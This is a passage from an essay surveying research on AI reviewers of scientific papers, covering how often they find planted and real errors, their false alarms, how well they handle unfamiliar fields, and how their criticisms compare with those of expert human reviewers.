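In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on 91 naturally occurring errors from 83 papers in ten fields. The papers' own authors had acknowledged every error, and each had led to a correction or retraction. The best model, o3, found 21.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1%, and the other models found 6% or less. Most of the errors o3 found were in equations and proofs. It missed all 27 cases of reused or manipulated images.

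Zhang and Abernethy tested models on 245 papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Each withdrawal notice named a specific error, and each model could report up to five problems per paper. By the strictest count, in which both judges had to agree, o3 found the error in 48.2% of the papers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 11.0%. About four-fifths of the papers were in mathematics or physics, where o3 seems to be strongest, which may explain part of the gap between its scores in the two studies.

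In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested their AI reviewer on both planted and natural errors. The reviewer runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and makes three passes, first outlining the paper, then taking detailed critical notes and finally writing the review. When they planted a contradiction in a paper's main claim, at least one of four reviews caught it more than 70% of the time. On the withdrawn papers that Zhang and Abernethy had assembled, the reviewer found 16.1% of the errors, or 26.1% if a similar complaint counted as a match. Every other system they tested also did worse on natural errors than on planted ones.

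Some of that drop may come from the change of field rather than the change from planted to real errors. The systems were designed for machine-learning papers, and the withdrawn papers were mostly mathematics and physics. The judge could also be too strict. One withdrawal notice cited a flaw in Lemma 9. The AI reviewer had objected that the proof relied on Lemmas 7 and 9 and that neither was convincing, but the judge didn't count this as an exact match. Still, the drop is large enough that scores on planted errors seem to predict performance on real ones poorly.

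Collections of confirmed errors leave out many of the mistakes that matter most for work across fields. Zhang and Abernethy removed errors that a reader couldn't find from the paper alone. Son and colleagues did the same, and kept only errors that the authors admitted. The arsenic life paper would not have qualified for their collection, since most of its authors still stood by their data when *Science* retracted it. Papers are also left out when specialists in different fields can't agree that they are wrong.

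AI reviewers have also looked for errors that nobody had confirmed beforehand. An agent tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published computational physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) describes agents as good at finding faults in decades-old papers. These results can't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many errors the agents missed.

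### The black spatula

A multiplication error in a widely reported study prompted one of the first projects of this kind. The study had found flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils, and many people threw theirs away. According to FlowingData's *bad plastics not as bad* (2024), the researchers correctly gave the reference dose for one of these chemicals as 7,000 nanograms a day per kilogram of body weight, but they calculated the limit for a 60-kilogram adult as 42,000 nanograms a day instead of 420,000. They had estimated that utensils exposed people to 34,700 nanograms a day, which is 83% of the wrong limit but only 8% of the right one.

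The Black Spatula Project, an open initiative started by Steve Newman, set out to learn how many such errors language models can find and how serious the errors are. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* reports that the project checked about 500 papers with models such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5, for between 15 cents and a few dollars each. About 10% of its results were false alarms. A second project, YesNoError, went through more than 37,000 papers in two months, but people had yet to check most of the errors it listed. Newman said the biggest bottleneck was finding experts to check reported errors.

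Once someone points to the multiplication in the spatula paper, anyone with a calculator can confirm that it's wrong. If all reported errors were this easy to check, false ones would take little time to dismiss.

### How often are AI reviewers wrong?

False positives are harder to count than detections because someone has to establish that each complaint is mistaken. Son and colleagues instead treated every report that didn't match a known error as false. By that measure, only 6.1% of o3's reports were right. The true share could be higher, since a paper may contain errors that nobody has noticed, though the team's case studies suggested that models rarely found such errors. In those case studies, experts in mathematics and materials science also saw models overlook the conventions of a field, which can easily lead a reviewer to report normal practice as a mistake.

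Zhang and Abernethy had their two judges check every complaint against the paper. The judges agreed that 29.5% of o3's complaints were right, and the figures for the other models ranged from 23% to 36%. Zubeldia and colleagues report much better results, with false-positive rates below 10% for most systems on papers without planted errors.

Reviewers that find more planted errors also tend to write more. These are some of Litvak's results:

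| System | Planted errors found (of 100) | Total criticisms of the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, longer reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial service | 30 | 125 |

The top system wrote about 51 criticisms per paper and found seven planted errors in each. Litvak didn't check whether the other criticisms were right. Many may well have been, since the original papers had faults of their own, but someone would have to read all the criticisms to find out.

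Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online and let users vote on its comments. Users voted on 690 comments, and 407 of the votes were favourable. A language model sorted the 283 unfavourable votes by their likely reason. It attributed 109 to false positives, 49 to trivial complaints and 63 to authors dismissing correct comments. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so the votes don't show how accurate the rest were.

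The worst results come from just asking a model whether a paper is wrong. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), researchers asked three freely available models whether published articles from eight journals contained clear errors. All three answered yes for most of the articles, and Gemma 3 27B did for almost all of them. The researchers spot-checked 30 articles and found that some of the alleged errors weren't errors and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Two seemed plausible but were too complex for the researchers to be sure.

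Stronger models may make fewer mistakes but still give readers too much to check. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* found that the latest models drew many of their "major" weaknesses from appendices, which hold optional experiments and supporting details. Such criticisms can be true but barely matter. The share of human reviewers' criticisms drawn from appendices has also risen recently, from 8.4% to 27.6%. Some of these reviewers are presumably repeating criticisms generated by AI.

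### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an editor has 100 papers, and 10 of them contain a serious error. An AI reviewer flags 60% of the flawed papers (6 of 10) and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones (18 of 90). Only 6 of its 24 flags, or a quarter, are correct.

There are so many false alarms because the editor has nine sound papers for every flawed one. Even a reviewer that caught every error would raise 10 true alarms and 18 false ones, so only 36% of its alarms would be right. Reducing the false alarms would help more. If the reviewer still caught 60% of the errors but wrongly flagged only 5% of the sound papers, it would raise an average of 6 true alarms and 4.5 false ones, and 57% would be right.

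A rate that low is hard to reach when a review contains many criticisms. If each criticism of a sound paper had an independent 5% chance of being a serious false alarm, a review with 20 criticisms would have a 64% chance of containing at least one serious false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰).

An AI reviewer's alarms are more likely to be right where errors are common. In the survey that found leakage or related faults in 53 of 100 neuropsychiatry papers, the reviewer from the first example would have raised about 32 true alarms and 9 false ones, so more than three-quarters would have been right. Errors may often be this common in papers that borrow methods from another field. However, the calculation assumes that the AI reviewer is as accurate on such papers as on others, which nobody has shown.

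An expert can tolerate many false alarms because each one takes little time to dismiss. If an AI reviewer objected to the missing weather data in the hypothetical pollution paper, an atmospheric scientist would know at once that the objection was right. The paper's two reviewers, who work in machine learning and public health, don't know the subject, and a false alarm could look just as convincing to them. An editor who ignores such objections will miss real errors, but acting on all of them holds up three sound papers for every flawed one.

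The editor could instead ask a specialist to check each alarm. Specialists are scarce, but the editor now needs them for 24 papers rather than 100, and can ask each of them a specific question. However, the specialists would not see the 4 flawed papers among the 76 that get no alarm.

This works less well for a claim that combines knowledge from two fields, because a specialist in one field may wrongly dismiss a correct claim. If the AI reviewer reports that the random split inflates the model's accuracy, for example, the atmospheric scientist might reply that random splits are standard in machine learning. The AI reviewer should state its two premises separately, so that each specialist can confirm the one from their own field.

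## Does an AI reviewer's skill carry over to fields it knows less well?

Some of the skill carries over. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the same AI reviewers on papers in astrophysics and machine learning, and the best ones found most of the planted errors in numbers and equations in both fields. These reviewers were much less consistent at catching errors in what a paper said about earlier work. GPT-5.5 caught 58% of those in machine learning but only 18% in astrophysics. This gap may be the best clue so far to how AI reviewers would handle papers that span fields, because such papers usually rely on at least one literature that the reviewer knows less well.

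### One test, two fields

The test used 15 astrophysics preprints posted on a single day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints posted on a single day in July. Every model's training data ends before both dates, so it could not have included any of the papers.

The team made four copies of each paper. One copy stayed clean, and each of the other three received four errors, one of each type. The errors came in three severities (subtle, clear and blatant), and every combination of type and severity appeared once per paper. These are some of the errors in the astrophysics papers:

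| Type | Subtle | Blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A figure quoted from another study rises from 14.3% to 16.5% | An upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays becomes a lower limit |
| Numbers | A value of 0.34 becomes 0.35 in the abstract only | 14 dwarf galaxies become 140 in the abstract only |
| Mathematics | A plus sign in a minor term becomes a minus | A formula adds a mass to quantities that have no units |
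| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | A finding about one kind of orbiting pair now covers all kinds |

That makes 12 errors per paper, or 360 in all, less three because one astrophysics paper had too few equations.

Twelve systems reviewed the papers. Six paired a single model (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro) with either a one-sentence prompt or the long structured prompt. Two more paired Claude Code, the agent that can run programs and download papers, with the same two prompts. The other four were Skepthical and three reviewers built by other groups, one of which reviewed only the astrophysics papers.

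The comparison between fields is imperfect because the machine-learning papers were shorter (typically 9 pages against 13) and had fewer displayed equations. A different language model also planted the errors in each field, so one field's errors may have been easier to find.

### How Skepthical reads a paper

Skepthical's four modules work at the same time, and a program assembles their findings into one review.

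In the general module, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write separate reports using the same checklist. It covers problems such as contradictions between sections and results that the paper mentions but never presents. GPT-5.4 does the open-ended reading, which may turn up concerns that the checklist leaves out.

In the mathematics module, one model first copies out the main equations and plans a check for each. A model from another company then confirms that the code for each check matches the paper. It also compares equations that the paper states without deriving with the standard forms it can recall. Computer algebra then tests whatever it can, including by putting random values into the equations. The comparison with standard forms is needed because a flawless derivation can start from the wrong equation, but it works only if the model can recall the field's standard equations correctly.

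The numbers module needs very little knowledge of the subject. Two models separately list numerical statements to check, such as the total of a table column, and the program keeps only those that appear on both lists. A third model re-reads each quoted passage without seeing the number the others reported, which guards against misread or invented figures. Ordinary code then does the arithmetic, and one more model reads the full paper to find mismatches that the earlier steps missed.

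The citations module selects the most important statements that rely on other papers, one per 10,000 characters of text, up to ten. It finds each cited paper on arXiv and downloads it. A model then compares the statement with the paper and chooses one of five verdicts, including "supported", "contradicted" and "unrelated". The model is instructed to use only the attached paper, not any prior knowledge of the work. A second pass checks up to three more statements that look suspicious.

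### Familiarity with a literature

These are the detection rates of the main systems, all with the structured prompt or, for Skepthical, the same instructions divided among its modules:

| System | Citation errors, astrophysics | Citation errors, machine learning | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 58% | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 58% | 53% | 72% |
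| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 27% | 37% | 51% |
| Claude Code | 27% | 60% | 61% | 73% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 53% | 71% | 77% |

Every system did better in machine learning than in astrophysics, but Skepthical's performance on citations differed far less between the two fields than the others' did. Each citation figure is based on about 45 errors, so the margins of error are wide, at roughly 9 points either way for GPT-5.5 in astrophysics and 14 in machine learning. Even so, the gap between GPT-5.5's two rates is too large to be due to chance. Skepthical's lead on citations in astrophysics is statistically significant by the team's test, but the small differences among the top four systems in machine learning are not.

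Zubeldia and colleagues give two explanations for the gap. One is that the errors differed between the two fields. Someone who knew the field could reject 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning without opening the cited paper, for instance because a well-known method was credited to the wrong work, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The other is that the models know the machine-learning literature better.

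To separate the two, the team calculated how the models would have done in machine learning with the same mix of errors as in astrophysics. Together, the three single models with the structured prompt caught 16.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning. With the astrophysics mix, they would have caught 39.6% in machine learning. The mix therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gain (7.8 of 30.7 points), and the rest came from better detection of the same kinds of error. This split depends on how Claude sorted the errors, which it did in a single pass. Nobody directly tested what the models knew about either literature.

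The effect of the prompt also suggests that knowledge of the field matters, since an instruction to check claims against the literature seems to help mainly when the model can recall that literature. With one sentence of instructions, GPT-5.5 caught only slightly fewer of the citation errors in astrophysics (22%) than in machine learning (29%). The structured prompt, which includes an instruction to check citations, doubled its rate in machine learning but did not raise it in astrophysics. The same prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's rate by 12 points in astrophysics and 44 in machine learning.

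Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* that memory might be so uneven because models learn best what their training text repeats. They readily produce general complaints, such as an inadequate literature review, but are less likely to produce a much rarer point, such as one about ambiguous verbs in Old Norse. If that is right, models should be weakest on the small specialist literatures for which editors also struggle to find reviewers. Astrophysics is probably a fairly easy case because so many of its papers are free to read online.

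Training a model on a field's reviews doesn't seem to be enough to make it good at finding errors in that field. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, found 1.7% of the errors in machine-learning papers and 1.1% of those in astrophysics papers. It may just be too small for the task.

The choice of model mattered more than the field. With the one-sentence prompt, detection rates in astrophysics ranged from 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for GPT-5.5. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* asked three models whether published articles contained clear errors, and the number of errors they alleged also depended much more on the model than on the journal.

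### Permission to look things up

Claude Code could have made up for gaps in its memory by downloading papers, and it had nearly the same instructions as Skepthical. In the astrophysics runs, it wrote 21 substantial programs to check calculations. It caught 91% of the errors in numbers, against 79% for the same model without tools, and 71% of those in mathematics, against 55%. However, it never downloaded a cited paper, perhaps because a wrong statement about an unfamiliar study doesn't look suspicious enough to prompt a search. Skepthical downloads papers whether or not anything looks wrong.

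This required step accounts for only part of Skepthical's success. Its reviews identified 21 of the 45 citation errors in astrophysics, and the citations module had caught 11 of them. The other ten, or 22% of the 45, appeared only elsewhere in the review, and a good single model finds about the same share without fetching anything. Reading the cited papers therefore seems to have roughly doubled the number of errors found, though Claude also judged which part of the review caught each error, and the team didn't test Skepthical without the module. Most of the errors the module missed were in statements it had never selected for checking. Checking more statements would presumably help, but Skepthical already costs $2.41 and takes about 24 minutes per paper, compared with 55 cents and two minutes for a single model with the structured prompt.

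When a paper spans several fields, requiring an AI reviewer to retrieve sources could expose some errors in claims outside the human reviewers' expertise. Suppose the invented pollution paper cites the study by Reid and colleagues to justify its use of satellite readings. Its two human reviewers might let the citation pass because neither knows atmospheric science. An AI reviewer that opened the study would find that Reid's team had added weather data to the satellite readings, and could ask why the pollution paper had not.

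Skepthical might fail here because it downloads papers only from arXiv, and much research on health and the environment appears elsewhere. More fundamentally, it reads only what the authors cite. Researchers who don't know that a random split is a problem are unlikely to cite the papers that explain why.

### False complaints about mathematics

Zubeldia and colleagues define a system's false-positive rate as the share of clearly wrong complaints among all those it makes about clean copies. Skepthical's rate was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. The single models with the structured prompt had rates of 3% to 6% in astrophysics and 11% to 23% in machine learning, where they also found more of the errors.

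Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these complaints were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints. Mathematical complaints made up half of all false positives. GPT-5.5 caught 91% of the mathematical errors planted in machine-learning papers, so the models can evidently find such errors, but they also report errors that don't exist. A larger share of the complaints would be right on papers that do contain a mistake.

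These rates are less certain than the detection rates. The three models that judged general complaints often disagreed, and no person checked their verdicts. Skepthical's own mathematics module decided whether complaints about mathematics were right, which may have favoured Skepthical. A human annotator did check the detections for one paper and agreed with the models on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the models had credited a reviewer with a detection that the annotator rejected.

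A much simpler set-up, GPT-5.5 with a 471-word prompt that named the four types of error, found 69% of all the errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, which is statistically level with Skepthical. But 17% of its complaints about clean astrophysics papers were wrong, as were 21% of those about clean machine-learning papers. An editor handling a paper outside their own field might therefore do better with Skepthical.

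### Microbes and cancer

A second study, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), compared models with experts on 24 papers that bear on whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice also contributes to breast cancer in people. The evidence conflicts, and judging it takes some knowledge of both viruses and tumours. The seven experts came from fields including oncology, virology, pathology and clinical microbiology. Three of them answered questions about each paper, as did GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller model from each of their developers.

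The experts often made different but compatible points, especially about a study's methods and limitations. The models' answers tended to include points from several experts. Most answers scored 2 or more on a 0-to-4 scale of how well they covered the experts' combined points. No model consistently resembled any one expert, and the researchers think the models were combining several kinds of expertise.

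That would be encouraging for work across fields, but the overlap could also come from length. The models wrote longer answers than the experts, and a longer list of points will naturally overlap with more people's lists. Even if the models did draw on several specialties, mentioning a virologist's point and then an oncologist's is easier than seeing that the two together undermine a conclusion. Evaluating the random split in the pollution paper requires combining points in this way.

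The models also had trouble finding contradictions within a paper. A human evaluator had identified 13 across the 24 papers. Given the full papers, GPT-5 and the smaller Gemini model each found one of these, and the other two models found none. When the researchers supplied only the passages that contained the contradictions, GPT-5 found 12 of the 13, the smaller Gemini model found 11 and GPT-5 Nano found 9. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no results. The researchers conclude that the models could find contradictions but lost that ability in long texts. However, a model given only a short passage could also guess that something in it was wrong, which must have helped. In the full papers, GPT-5 also found five contradictions that the evaluator had missed, though it reported two that weren't real.

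The models differed in how much evidence they required. One of the 24 papers examined public data linking changes in mouse populations to breast cancer rates. The models were asked which of ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer the paper helped to meet. One Gemini model chose eight and the other chose all ten. Both accepted a correlation as evidence for criteria that call for experiments or clinical data. GPT-5 applied the criteria about as strictly as the experts did. A paper on the border between two fields could therefore get a much easier review from one model than from another, just as the arsenic paper got an easier review from reviewers with the wrong background.

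All seven experts worked at one South African university, and the papers concerned one virus and one cancer. The experts' specialties are also closely related medical fields, so combining them is probably easier than combining, say, atmospheric science with machine learning.

### Quality scores in different disciplines

Studies that ask models to score papers cover many more disciplines. Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, has led several of these studies using the Research Excellence Framework, in which experts grade the research of British universities. The grades of individual articles are secret, so he compares a model's scores with the average grade of the department that submitted each article.

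*In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) tested the small model ChatGPT 4o-mini on up to 200 articles in each of 34 fields. The correlation between its scores and the average grades of the articles' departments ranged from −0.12 in clinical medicine to 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, and was 0.08 in philosophy. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The articles came from the highest- and lowest-graded departments, which makes good and bad work easier to tell apart.

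The differences between fields may not be stable. Thelwall (2025), in *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?*, scored 104,187 articles with the model Gemma 3 27B and found a positive correlation in all 34 fields, including clinical medicine. The correlation was weak in most fields, averaging 0.24.

In both studies the models saw only titles and abstracts. Abstracts don't give enough detail to check a method, so the scores are informed guesses about quality. Langfeldt and colleagues drew the same conclusion when three models scored 58 articles from one department about as well from the abstract as from the full text. So a high correlation in psychology is weak evidence that a model would catch errors in a psychology paper.

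The studies suggest that models score some subjects more favourably than others. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026), two models scored 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells than to work on patients, students and surveys, which could reflect real differences in quality. But Gemma 3 27B scored machine-learning research relatively higher than GPT-OSS-120B did, and since the two models disagreed systematically about the same articles, at least one of them must be biased. The score of a paper that applies machine learning to patient surveys may therefore depend on which model the editor uses.

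In *MMReview*, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on a ten-point scale with those of human reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4's scores differed from the human reviewers' by an average of 1.3 points in engineering, 2.1 in artificial intelligence, 2.3 in the natural sciences and 2.4 in the social sciences. ChatGPT-4o's gaps were larger in every discipline, ranging from 3.7 points in engineering to 5.7 in the natural sciences. I would not trust the order of the disciplines.

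The engineering and natural science figures for all four models compared are multiples of a third of a point, as one would expect if each figure were based on only three papers.

### Errors that need both fields

A search of preprints posted since 2025 found no experiment that plants errors where two fields meet. It also found none that gives the models in a panel the roles of specialists from different disciplines and measures which errors they catch. Such experiments may exist elsewhere. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of AI reviewers, describes many that divide the reviewing among several models, but by task rather than by discipline. For example, one model might check whether the research is new while another reads the figures.

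The most relevant data may be in the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues. A few of its machine-learning papers apply the methods to other subjects, including solar and wind power, surgical robots and quantum computing hardware. The team did not report results for these papers separately. Someone else could do so because the data are public, but four such papers would contain only 48 planted errors, and these are misquoted sources and altered numbers, as in the other papers.

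The existing evidence is a reasonable guide to how an AI reviewer will handle uncovered claims. It will probably check sums and internal consistency about as well in an unfamiliar field as in a familiar one. It will be worse at noticing that a paper misreports the unfamiliar field's literature, unless something makes it read the sources. It may also miss the field's unwritten conventions, since *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that models had a limited grasp of such conventions even within single fields.

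A model's performance on combined-knowledge claims is harder to predict, because the model has to recall a fact from each field and then connect them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model reviewing the pollution paper has a 95% chance of recalling that test data must be independent and a 70% chance of recalling that neighbouring squares share the same air. If these chances are independent, it recalls both facts 67% of the time. If it then connects them in half of those cases, it catches the error 33% of the time, although it knows each field fairly well. Nobody has measured the real numbers.

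GPT-5.5's 18% on citation errors in astrophysics probably understates how well it would recall the facts that expose the random split, because those facts are in textbooks, while the citation errors often depended on a detail of one particular study. It is less certain whether a model would connect those facts to the split. The microbes and cancer study suggests that models connect two statements much more readily when someone has already put them side by side, but both of those statements were in the paper. In the random split example, the fact about the air may not be.

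A model could also catch the random split without combining knowledge from the two fields, because statistical ecologists have written about the problem at length and the model may simply recognise it. To test whether a model can combine knowledge, experimenters would therefore need errors that no one has described in print and that specialists from both fields have confirmed. They could plant three errors in each paper: one that a specialist in the first field could catch alone, one that a specialist in the second field could catch alone, and one that requires knowledge of both fields. If a model caught the first two and missed the third, the experimenters could give it the two relevant facts and ask it to review the paper again. Catching the error this time would suggest that the model had failed to recall the facts during the first review, while missing it again would suggest that the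 model couldn't combine them.

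## How do AI reviews compare with reviews by experts in the field?

In one large study, scientists who rated reviews of papers in their own fields thought the best AI reviewer was about as good as the best human one. The AI reviewer was wrong more often but made fewer trivial complaints. In a second large study, AI had a much bigger lead over human reviewers and made fewer mistakes than paid experts. The results probably differ largely because the studies used different judges and checked the reviews against different standards. This matters for papers that span several fields, because few people can check reviews of them.

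### How 45 scientists rated the criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Seungone Kim and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, 73 of them from Nature Communications. The journals had published the human reviews, and each paper's authors had posted the version that the reviewers saw. Three AI reviewers, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, read the same version. They were agents that could open supplementary files, run code and search the web, except sites that might hold the published paper or its reviews. Each could make up to five criticisms per paper and had to support them with quotations. Human reviewers could make any number of criticisms and made about nine each.

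The team split every review into single criticisms, 2,960 in all, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating them. Each scientist worked on papers from their own subfield and answered up to three questions about a criticism:

1. Is it correct and clearly stated? The scientists had to answer no if they had even a slight doubt.
2. If so, is it significant, marginal (a misprint, for example) or too minor to include?
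3. If it is at least marginal, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

Each question depends on the answer to the one before, because there is no point in asking whether a false criticism is important, or whether a trivial one needs more evidence. The team called a criticism "fully positive" if it was correct, significant and well supported.

For each paper, the scientist also picked the best and worst of the human reviewers, usually out of three. The table shows how the criticisms divide, averaged over papers:

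| Reviewer | Wrong or unclear | Correct, but minor or poorly supported | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 7.7% | 44.1% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.8% | 26.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.3% | 30.6% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 18.1% | 31.7% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 20.9% | 42.9% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often than those of the top-rated human (86.2% against 92.3%), but the correct ones were usually important. GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human on fully positive criticisms by a statistically significant margin. Claude and Gemini were level with the top-rated human on that measure, and all three models beat the lowest-rated human.

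The limit of five criticisms may have raised the AI reviewers' percentages by giving them a reason to leave out minor points, whereas journal reviewers often list misprints too. It certainly lowered their totals. Counting each scientist's ratings separately, the top-rated humans made 544 fully positive criticisms and GPT-5.2 made 259, so an author would have got about twice as many useful points from the top-rated human. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, and the other two models did so on a little under a third.

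Individual ratings are not very reliable. For 27 papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms and agreed with the first about correctness 85.8% of the time and about significance 59.9% of the time. Because most criticisms are correct, the team's statistics imply that the two would have agreed about correctness about 80% of the time by chance. Averages over hundreds of criticisms are more reliable. Each pair of scientists specialized in the same subfield, and raters from two different fields would probably agree less about a paper that spans both.

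The papers covered 27 subjects, from optics to ecology, a much wider range than in most tests of AI reviewers, but Kim and colleagues did not report results separately for papers that combine fields. If a paper contained an uncovered claim, the scientist who rated criticisms of it may also have come from the wrong field. All 82 papers were eventually published, so none can have had an error that made a journal reject it for good.

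### Shared criticisms

Kim and colleagues also measured how often criticisms from two reviewers matched, meaning that they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. For example, a complaint that a figure lacks error bars would not match a complaint about its colours. GPT-5.4 did the matching and agreed with human judgements on 92.7% of a test set. Of the pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers, 21% matched, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

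Those figures partly reflect the length of the reviews. If two AI reviews make four criticisms each and share three, then of the 16 possible pairs with one criticism from each review, three match, or 19%. If two human reviews make nine criticisms each and share three, only three of 81 pairs match, or 4%. The real averages are close to these. Two AI reviewers therefore seem to share about as many points as two humans do, but the shared points make up most of a short AI review and only about a third of a long human one. Asking AI reviewers for the five most important problems must also make them more likely to choose the same ones.

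A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points in a human's review, about as many as a second human did (25.8%). *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers, cites a similar finding for the much older GPT-4. Three AI reviewers together raised 46.3% of the human criticisms. They raised 59.2% of the criticisms that specialists rated fully positive, but still missed about four in ten of these most valued points.

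The three AI reviewers were far better at finding the right part of the paper. In 83.0% of cases, at least one of them criticised the same part as the human did. This could mislead an editor who relies on an AI reviewer to cover an unfamiliar subject. In the invented pollution paper, an AI reviewer might complain that the table of accuracy figures lacks error bars. The editor could then assume that the table had been properly checked, although nobody had mentioned the random split.

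About 26% of the AI criticisms had no match in any human review. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct and 48.1% fully positive, so an author would get roughly one new and valuable point from every two AI reviews. The team has released the data, so someone could find out how many of these points drew on a subject that the human reviewers didn't know.

### When a field's customs look like faults

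The scientists also wrote comments, 260 of which described a weakness of the AI reviewers. The most common weakness, described in 54 comments, was ignorance of field norms. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that outsiders could not reproduce the result in a paper from LHCb, an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN, because the researchers had not published some of the simulation-based numbers used in their analysis. The specialist agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant. CERN keeps such material internal, and physicists do not expect authors to share it.

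Kim and colleagues say that criticisms of this kind are usually accurate by a general scientific standard but too severe for the field. In another 46 comments, the complaint was that demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. When a paper spans several fields, an AI reviewer has more customs to get wrong. It might ask for the hospital records used in the pollution paper to be published, for instance, because machine-learning researchers often publish their data, while hospitals generally have to keep patients' records private.

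A reviewer who ignores custom has an advantage when the custom is bad. Random splits were normal in large-scale ecological mapping for a decade, and an AI reviewer that objected to one would have been right. A specialist who had used them all that time might well have replied that the reviewer didn't understand the field. The study by Kim and colleagues would have counted that reply as evidence of an AI weakness, because all the raters came from the paper's own subfield. Some of the 54 comments could therefore be about sound objections. Even the CERN case is open to argument, because only members of the collaboration can consult the unpublished material.

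The two objections would look much the same to an editor, because in both cases the authors did skip something that good practice generally requires. But splitting the forest data by location removed most of the model's apparent accuracy, while publishing the LHCb parameters would let others check the measurement without changing it. An editor who doesn't know a field's customs could ask the authors how their main result would change if they followed the AI reviewer's recommendation.

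In another 37 comments, AI reviewers made the simpler mistake of saying that a paper lacked something it contained. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 said that a study of future air quality in China ignored climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine-particle pollution in heavily polluted regions. The bias is real, but the paper described a procedure to correct it and gave the equation. The team thinks the AI reviewers lost such details when they ran out of room for everything they had read and had to summarise it.

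A specialist could easily miss mistakes like this. If an editor asked an atmospheric scientist whether climate models have this bias, the scientist would say yes and the criticism would look confirmed, so someone also has to check it against the paper.

### Statistics and code

In another 132 comments, the scientists described the AI reviewers' strengths. The largest group, 45 comments, praised their attention to statistics. The AI reviewers noticed problems that human reviewers often overlook, including data wrongly treated as independent, missing validation splits and poor reporting of uncertainty. Another 28 comments praised them for reading the authors' code, where they found bugs and data leakage that the paper's text did not reveal.

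In one paper, researchers used a neural network to describe the electrons in a solid. GPT-5.2 noticed that an equation in the text did not match the algorithm. It then opened the code and found that the program could do the calculation in two ways, and readers could not tell which one the researchers had used. The specialist was impressed, and admitted to not regularly checking code because it takes so long.

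These strengths are suited to catching data leakage, a common error in papers that borrow machine learning. An AI reviewer that routinely checks whether the data points are independent already has one of the two facts needed to see that the random split is a mistake, and the other does not depend on unwritten custom. This is probably the most encouraging evidence so far about combined-knowledge claims. However, it consists of remarks about errors the AI reviewers caught, and nobody counted the similar errors they missed.

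The scientists also listed knowledge of the subject among the strengths, in 27 comments. They praised AI reviewers for recognising, for example, that a term or method implied something the authors had not shown. The models' knowledge of subfields seems patchy, and an editor from outside the field cannot easily tell where the gaps are.

### Claude against paid experts

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI with human reviewers who had strong incentives to do well. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before they are submitted to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers, who must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of suggestions. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. The study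 covers all 124 eligible papers submitted between 2019 and 2026, and 134 human reviews of them.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had a specially written prompt and searched the web an average of 12.4 times per review. GPT-5.5 compared the human and AI reviews of each paper twice, once in each order, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

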